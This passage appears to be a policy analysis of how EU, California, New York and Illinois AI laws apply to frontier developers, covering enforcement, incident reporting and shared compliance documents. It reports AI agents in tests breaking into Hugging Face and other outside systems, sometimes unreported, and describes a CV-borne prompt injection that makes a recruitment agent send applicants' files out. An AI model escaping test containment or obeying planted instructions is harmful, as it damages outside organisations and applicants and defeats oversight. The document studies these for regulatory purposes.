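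The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it can't cover tests of a model already on sale. According to Faisal, the Anthropic incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. The exemption may not apply to the first two, but the Commission would need to establish when each test took place. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was on sale in the EU when the tests ran, the exemption may not apply to it either.

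The Commission's broad reading seems better for a model that a company later sells, because the Act contains duties that make sense only before release. The argument for an exemption is stronger for a model that never leaves the company, because it does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. But exempting it would be perverse, because a developer that considered a model too dangerous to sell could go on testing it with fewer legal duties than if it had sold it.

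**One argument avoids the exemption.** OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models with systemic risk, and both have signed the Code of Practice, which requires a company-wide safety framework. If tests of an unreleased model escaped because of weak security or careless supervision, the Commission could ask whether the same weaknesses affect models on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab suggested something similar to Soares, namely that regulators examine whether companies keep their commitments under the Code.

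OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. The duties had applied for almost a year by then, so OpenAI could already have been in breach. But it could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct that predates that power. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August, such as a flawed risk assessment that the company had not corrected.

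In Anthropic's case, it is also unclear whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission asked about this, which suggests that it did not know. If all three organisations were elsewhere and had no European customers, Anthropic could deny any effect on the EU market. The broad reading would still apply, because a company has to assess risks before anyone knows whom an accident will affect.

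### Whether the existing powers are enough

In September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the AI Office has the legal powers but told Soares that it needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

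For models on the market, the claim is largely right. The Commission can demand a company's records, have its own experts test the model and remove the model from sale. Few other regulators can do as much. The EU had to negotiate for months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse such access.

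The Commission's powers are weaker for a model in testing, because an order to remove a model from the market has no effect if it was never there. The Commission would have to order safeguards instead, and it could do so only if it won the argument about the exemption. Pandit also warned that a provider can say it has shut a model down and moved to another one. He would like regulators to specify which safeguards they might require, including cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem.

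A greater weakness is that the AI Office has to know that something went wrong. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. According to Bot Mutiny, the scientific panel's experts worried that many other incidents may go unreported. A company may also be unaware of an incident, as Anthropic apparently was until it searched its records.

Anthropic reported three such incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. An outside inspector who examined 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. Occasional spot checks would therefore miss almost all such incidents. To find them, an inspector would need to search the complete records automatically or receive alerts when a test environment connects to an outside system.

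Employees can report violations confidentially through the Commission's whistleblower tool, which gives the Commission one source of information that does not depend on a company's honesty. The tool could reveal an incident that managers had decided not to report, but not one that nobody in the company had noticed.

### Proposals for independent verification

In November three organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell in publishing an open letter to the EU's heads of government. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on training compute and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and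 removal from the market where necessary.

Checking compute would be the easier part. If the developer in the example reports 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an inspector could compare that figure with the bills for 10,000 chips over 84 days. The developer would need to explain a bill for twice as many chip-hours.

Test results take more work to check, because the inspector would need the same model and tools, and enough computing power to repeat the important tests. Article 92 already allows this, so the main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. Repeating a test would show whether a developer had underestimated its model, but not whether agents had escaped during an earlier run. To find that out, the inspector would need the original records and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

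METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an outside examination can be useful, since it added the number of agents on the message board and a different account of their aims. But METR has no legal power to demand records, so it can investigate only what a company lets it see. The AI Office has that power but few people with METR's experience. The Act lets the office appoint independent experts for evaluations, which could combine legal power with experience if the experts' pay and access did not depend on the company under investigation.

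Some members of the European Parliament want to add liability rules to the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of von der Leyen's political group, has complained that liability has been neglected and that enforcement falls short of what he would like. Liability would give companies a reason to contain their tests even if the AI Office never inspected them, although a victim would still have to find out which company's agent had caused the damage.

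The open letter also supports an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. Separately, Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, backed by 20 other countries and the EU. Such a body could compare incidents that reach several countries, as the attack on Hugging Face did. But the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, the body might for now have to work without the government best placed to inspect them.

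## 2025 to 2027: Using one set of documents and controls under several laws

From January 2027, the developer in the example will have duties under four laws. Its new model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its annual revenue is $2 billion, so it counts as a large frontier developer under the California, New York and Illinois laws. The EU also presumes that the model has systemic risk. If the developer wrote separate documents for each authority, most of the facts in them would be the same.

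*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international frameworks have converged on how to govern frontier AI. They require developers to identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk of catastrophe and disclose their safety plans. The frameworks differ more in what they cover.

### What the developer can reuse

The table is for a developer that has prepared its documents for the EU's Code of Practice and wants to use them in the three states.

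| Item | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Reuse in the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Risk tiers, safeguards and responsibilities; unredacted copy to the AI Office | Ten topics, published | Same ten topics "in detail", published | Same ten topics, published, from 2028 | With additions |
| Report on each model | Full report to the AI Office | Short public report with risk summaries | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | With additions |
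| Evaluation results | All relevant results, methods and sample outputs | Summary | Summary | Summary | As they stand |
| Security measures | A security goal and measures to meet it | Description of how the company protects unreleased weights | As in California | As in California, from 2028 | As they stand |
| Incident procedure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Separate |
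| Responsible people | Four responsibilities across the company | Description of internal governance | As in California, plus three named contacts | As in New York; governance from 2028 | With additions |

Evaluation results are the easiest to reuse. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state prescribes specific tests, and the same is true of Illinois. The developer can therefore summarise the results of its 50 network break-in tasks for all three states. It may need an extra test for extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk includes but the developer's EU scenarios might not cover.

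Developers can also use the same security controls, such as encrypting model weights, under EU and New York law. They only have to change the published description, leaving out details that would help someone steal the weights.

The safety framework needs more work because the Code has a close counterpart for only seven of the ten topics in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The developer has to add text on the other three: how it incorporates national and international standards, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

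A developer that writes its framework to New York's stricter wording should be able to use the same text in all three states. Gluck thinks New York's choice of "handles" over "approaches" may make no practical difference, but satisfying the stricter reading takes little effort.

The developer can base its public model report on a shortened version of the one it gives the AI Office, but it must add a few items, such as the supported languages and a way to contact the developer.

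The four EU responsibilities are a good basis for describing internal governance, but New York and Illinois also want first, second and third contacts who can answer their questions. For these roles, the developer could name people who already deal with the AI Office.

The developer must arrange the annual Illinois audit separately, although the auditor will read the same framework and test records. California's Attorney General and the AI Office can also read the published version of the audit report. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

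### Clauses that accept compliance with another law

Even when two laws impose similar duties, a company must comply with each separately unless a legal provision lets one act of compliance satisfy both.

The equivalence clauses in the three state laws are the most direct. Under California's clause, the Office of Emergency Services first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's. Once a developer declares that it will follow those federal rules, it complies with California's reporting section by meeting them, and it violates California law if it breaks them.

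The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same clause, but the developer must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. The Illinois clause can cover the whole Illinois Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal rules must be equivalent on catastrophic risk and independent audits as well as on incident reports.

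Congress has passed no such law, although a federal guidance document could also qualify. None of the three clauses lets a state accept EU compliance. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly would do so for one of the duties. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would satisfy that duty if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

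EU law has several devices of its own:

- **Presumption of conformity.** A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets the benefit of the presumption, but only for the requirements the standard covers.
- **Deemed compliance.** Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's security requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The maker has to demonstrate the necessary level of protection in its declaration of conformity.
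- **Combined files.** A maker of AI for a regulated product, such as a medical device, can put the AI Act's documentation in the technical file it already keeps under the product law.
- **Assessments that build on one another.** Some deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. If they have already done a data protection impact assessment, they can build on it.

The last method would help the bank that uses a credit scorer, because its data protection assessment already describes the system, the applicants and the risks to their privacy. The bank would still have to add other possible harms, such as discrimination, and explain who oversees the system and how applicants can complain. A private hotel chain using the recruitment agent would not need the second assessment, because the duty mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and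 companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the duty begins on 2 December 2027. Deployers will have to use the final template and notify the authority of the results, so a bank can reuse the content of its earlier assessment but cannot just send a copy.

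### ISO, NIST, European and OECD frameworks

Companies often organise their compliance around one of four voluntary texts. They serve different purposes:

| Text | What it contributes | Outside check | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A system for managing an organisation's AI work | An accredited body can certify it | No presumption of conformity |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A common vocabulary and a list of risk management activities | None | None |
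| European quality-management standard (prEN 18286) | Procedures for providers of high-risk systems | Depends on the type of system | Presumption for the duties it covers, once the EU cites it |
| OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Comparable public answers from companies | None | None |

**ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard for AI management, requires an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, check its own performance and correct problems. The developer can use this structure to decide who maintains each document and when they review it. This helps prevent a common failure, in which one team updates the safety framework while another leaves an old version on the website.

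The NIST framework sorts risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means understanding where and how people will use a system, and "measure" means testing and tracking its risks. NIST also publishes crosswalks, which pair parts of its framework with related parts of other texts, including ISO/IEC 42001 and guidelines from Singapore and Japan. A crosswalk helps a company find overlap, but satisfying one text doesn't prove that the company satisfies the other. NIST's early crosswalk to EU law, from January 2023, used the proposed AI Act, before negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models.

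The NIST framework has legal force in some places. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have no such defence, but they require large developers to explain how they incorporate standards, and developers can draw on their ISO and NIST work in that explanation.

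**The European quality-management standard** is the closest of the four to the AI Act, because European standards bodies wrote it for Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. Nannini and colleagues report that it completed public consultation in January 2026, ahead of the other main standards. The software firm behind the recruitment agent can use it to organise design checks, testing, supplier management and incident reporting. The standard does not give the model's developer a presumption that it meets its duties under the separate chapter on general-purpose models.

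**The Hiroshima reporting framework** is a questionnaire in which companies explain how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers, which cover topics including risk assessment, security, incident management and labels for AI-generated content. Because all the companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than their own policies. The OECD does not verify the answers, so they are not evidence of compliance.

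### Why ISO/IEC 42001 certification is not enough

Suppose the software firm offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its recruitment agent complies with the AI Act. The certificate covers the firm's management, so an auditor would check that the firm has a process for finding bias, follows it and corrects problems. The AI Act's requirements apply to the agent itself. If the agent recommended 30% of younger applicants but only 18% of equally qualified older ones, it could break the rules even if the firm's management system was sound.

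The texts also define risk differently. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. That effect could include lost sales or damage to its reputation. Under the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, so an unfair rejection matters even if the firm loses no customers.

The firm also chooses what a certificate covers. It might include its customer service products and leave out the recruitment agent. The EU has not made ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so an authority does not have to presume that a certified firm complies with the Act. It can still consider the firm's records as evidence, and a firm that has kept them properly will find it much easier to prepare for the European standard.

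### One theft under four laws

On Wednesday 7 April 2027, the developer discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of its new model. Nobody has been hurt. On Monday 26 April, police tell the developer that a gang used the stolen model to attack a hospital's network and that a patient died as a result.

| Law | Relevant definition | Recipient | Deadline after the theft | Deadline after news of the death |
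|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach; later, a death to which the model contributed | AI Office | 12 April | 6 May |
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services | None | 11 May |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Office within the Department of Financial Services | None | 29 April |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | None | 29 April |

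Two shorter deadlines might apply. If the attack caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office by 28 April, under the two-day limit described in BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the gang were still attacking hospitals and posed an imminent risk of death, all three states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the thief had also copied users' conversations from the same server, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would normally require a separate report within 72 hours.

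The states also start the reporting period at different points. In New York and Illinois, it begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and in California it begins when the developer discovers the incident. An investigator should therefore record when each fact reached the company, as well as when managers confirmed what had happened.

SB 53 itself has two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under the one for reports to the state, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the one in the whistleblower provisions, it also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. Weights are arguably property, so on 7 April the theft might meet the second definition but not the first. Summaries can get this difference wrong. Gluck's chart, for example, includes loss of property in the reporting definition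 for a loss of control, but the enacted text does not.

The developer can still use one investigation for every report. The three states ask for almost the same facts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The AI Office also asks for the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The developer could keep one factual record and draw the shorter state reports from it.

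It would have to start that record before any incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's concern that, by the time a provider learns of an incident, useful evidence is often scattered, short-lived and easy to overwrite. Companies still have to interpret for themselves what triggers a report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents partly open.

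A sensible procedure would use the strictest deadline for each kind of event and then check each definition separately. The developer could also tell the states about the theft on 12 April, when it reports to the AI Office. It would have no duty to do so, but the notice would let the states prepare for misuse of the model, and their public records laws exempt reports of critical safety incidents.

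### An agent under several EU laws

Nannini and colleagues' twelve-step compliance process for agents combines the AI Act with eight other sets of EU rules. The recruitment agent they use as an example also comes under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A marketing agent might come under online platform law if it publishes posts, and a finance agent under investment law if it gives investment advice. Changing what an agent can do may therefore bring it under another law.

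In June 2027, someone hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruitment agent follows it and emails 3,000 applicants' files to an outside address. The software firm supplies the agent as an app that hotel managers install on their phones, so it is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Law | Who is responsible | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Hotel chain, which decides how to use the data; software firm, which handles it for the chain | The firm tells the chain without undue delay. The chain tells the data protection authority within 72 hours unless a risk to applicants is unlikely, and tells the applicants if the risk is high |
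| Cyber Resilience Act | Software firm, as manufacturer | If the flaw counts as an actively exploited vulnerability, an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
| Product Liability Directive | Software firm, as manufacturer | No report, but possible compensation for certain kinds of damage |
| AI Act | Software firm, as provider | No report under the high-risk rules until December 2027; after that, a report to a national authority if the incident is serious |

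The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the firm was careless. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover the loss of a job opportunity by itself, so an applicant the agent unfairly rejected would have to use discrimination or data protection law.

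The same controls can serve several of these laws. If the agent can send email only to addresses in the applicant register, the hidden instruction fails. This limit protects personal data, makes the product more secure and gives the firm a better defence in court. A record of the agent's tool calls would help the hotel chain find out whose files left the system, the firm identify the flaw, and a court decide what caused the damage.

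Record retention is harder to harmonise. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control for at least six months. A product liability claim can be brought years later, and a court may presume that a product was defective if the firm fails to disclose relevant evidence. But the GDPR does not let a firm keep personal data longer than necessary, so keeping every applicant's file for ten years in case somebody sues would be hard to justify. The firm could instead keep a record of the agent's actions with reference numbers and delete most of the personal details, although it would still have to justify keeping any record that could identify someone.

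A company's role under one law also doesn't automatically carry over to another. The hotel chain is the deployer under the AI Act and the controller under the GDPR, so it is responsible for more of the data protection work than someone reading only the AI Act would expect. A shared incident plan has to name who acts under each law, or each company may assume that the other has sent the report.

### How companies do it in practice

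Most large developers already had safety policies when the first of these laws took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five versions date from April to September 2025, before California enacted SB 53.

Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and released it on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53 before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, along with safeguards and incident response. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, it serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements",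 while the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says the older policy reflects what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

A company that fails to follow its own framework violates SB 53, so it has a legal reason to put ambitious or experimental promises in a separate voluntary policy. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including those in a voluntary policy. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a prosecutor could argue that a detailed voluntary policy is a framework too.

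In July 2026, OpenAI instead explained how its existing practices match the EU's Code. This avoids two policies that might conflict, but readers have to work out which practices the company regards as legal duties.

A template by METR shows how a single document can keep track of this. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November METR added material based on SB 53 and a key showing whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither. The new version also has a section on risks from internal use. Its summary says that the framework aims to meet or exceed both the Code and SB 53, and a footnote links that sentence to California's requirement to incorporate international standards, so the sentence serves both laws. METR warns that the template may not be fully compliant and does not present it as enough to make risks acceptable.

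Staff also need to know which rules apply to their work. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a short reference for employees of frontier developers that brings together the EU and Californian rules on incidents, evaluations, risk management and whistleblowers. It can help an engineer recognise an incident, but it is not intended as a substitute for the official texts.

These documents show how companies organise their paperwork, but not how much time a shared system saves or whether it leads to safer models. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois as part of a shift from transparency to verification, which should make it easier to tell whether companies follow what they publish.

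### Where a shared document fails

A framework that uses only the American definition of catastrophic risk can miss harms that matter in the EU. Suppose criminals used a model to defraud a million people of €2,000 each, for a total loss of €2 billion. If each fraud counted as a separate incident, each would fall far below the state laws' threshold of $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The AI Office could still regard the fraud as a systemic risk because the harm spreads at scale.

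The laws can also differ on who needs a framework. A company that fine-tunes the developer's new model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP would probably become the provider of a model with systemic risk under the Commission's guidelines, because it used more than a third of the original 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would not seem to be a frontier developer in California, where a company has to use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. New York's Act has the further condition that the model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

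The AI Office receives the developer's full framework and model report, while the American laws rely mainly on publication. The developer therefore needs a complete master text and a redacted public version. If the public version gives the impression that outside experts found no problems, but the confidential report lists several, the developer could face a claim that it misled the public.

Breaking a promise made in a published document that is shared across several laws can lead to several penalties. If the developer promises in 2028 to have outsiders test every model before release and then skips the test once, each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. All three laws describe their duties as cumulative, so paying one state would not stop the others from seeking penalties. The Commission could also impose a fine of up to about $60 million if skipping the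 test also breached the AI Act.

The state bans on misleading statements exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption protects a company that makes an honest mistake about a model's abilities, but it gives less protection to one that copies a sentence from its EU framework without checking that staff in California follow it. Lawyers may respond by replacing "will test" with "may test", which reduces the company's legal risk but makes the document less useful.

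A shared document can have a heading for every requirement and still not guide a decision. "We assess models against appropriate thresholds and apply suitable safeguards" would fit the structure of all four laws, but an engineer whose model had completed 22 break-in tasks would not know from this whether to add a filter, restrict access or stop the release. The AI Office could reject such a framework because the Code requires measurable tiers. The state laws have no equivalent minimum, so state officials might have to accept it.

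A company can test its framework on a past case before publishing it. It could give the framework and an earlier model's results to employees who did not work on that model, and ask what safeguards they would require. If their answers differ widely, the framework is too vague, even if its headings match the laws.

### The case for and against mutual recognition

The simplest way to reduce duplication would be mutual recognition, under which each authority accepts compliance with another's rules. The argument for it is strongest among the three states. Their laws share one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so a second review of the same framework would add little. Companies could spend less time reformatting documents and more on testing, and authorities with few technical staff could concentrate on cases nobody else had examined.

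Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues for a federal standard. Anthropic wants it to set flexible transparency rules for the largest developers and explicitly prohibit lying about compliance or punishing employees who raise concerns. A federal standard would remove duplication among state laws but leave the differences between US and EU law.

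Recognition of whole laws is harder to defend between the EU and California. If the AI Office accepted compliance with SB 53, a company could set its own risk thresholds without meeting the Code's minimum standards for testing. If California accepted compliance with the Code, researchers and journalists could lose access to companies' frameworks, because the Code requires publication only in some cases. The Code is also voluntary, so California would have to decide what to do if a signatory withdrew.

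Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a related objection, arguing that California would have to enforce SB 53 through media reports, whistleblower tips and its Attorney General's suspicions. An authority that accepted compliance with SB 53 would therefore often rely on a company's own claims. Recognition could also spread mistakes. If one regulator missed a flaw in an evaluation and three others accepted its conclusion, nobody would check the model again.

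A more promising option is for authorities to accept the same evidence but draw their own conclusions. Medicine regulators in the EU and the United States already rely on each other's factory inspections for many medicines, but each decides which medicines to approve. Similarly, the AI Office could accept test results from an Illinois auditor with the right expertise, and Illinois could accept an evaluation by an independent expert appointed by the AI Office. Both would need the methods and original records, not just a one-page certificate, to judge whether the test covered what their own law requires.

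Authorities would also need a secure way to exchange confidential reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's law already lets its new office send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to "other governmental entities". The law does not specify whether these include foreign authorities, so New York might need a separate agreement before sharing a report with the AI Office.
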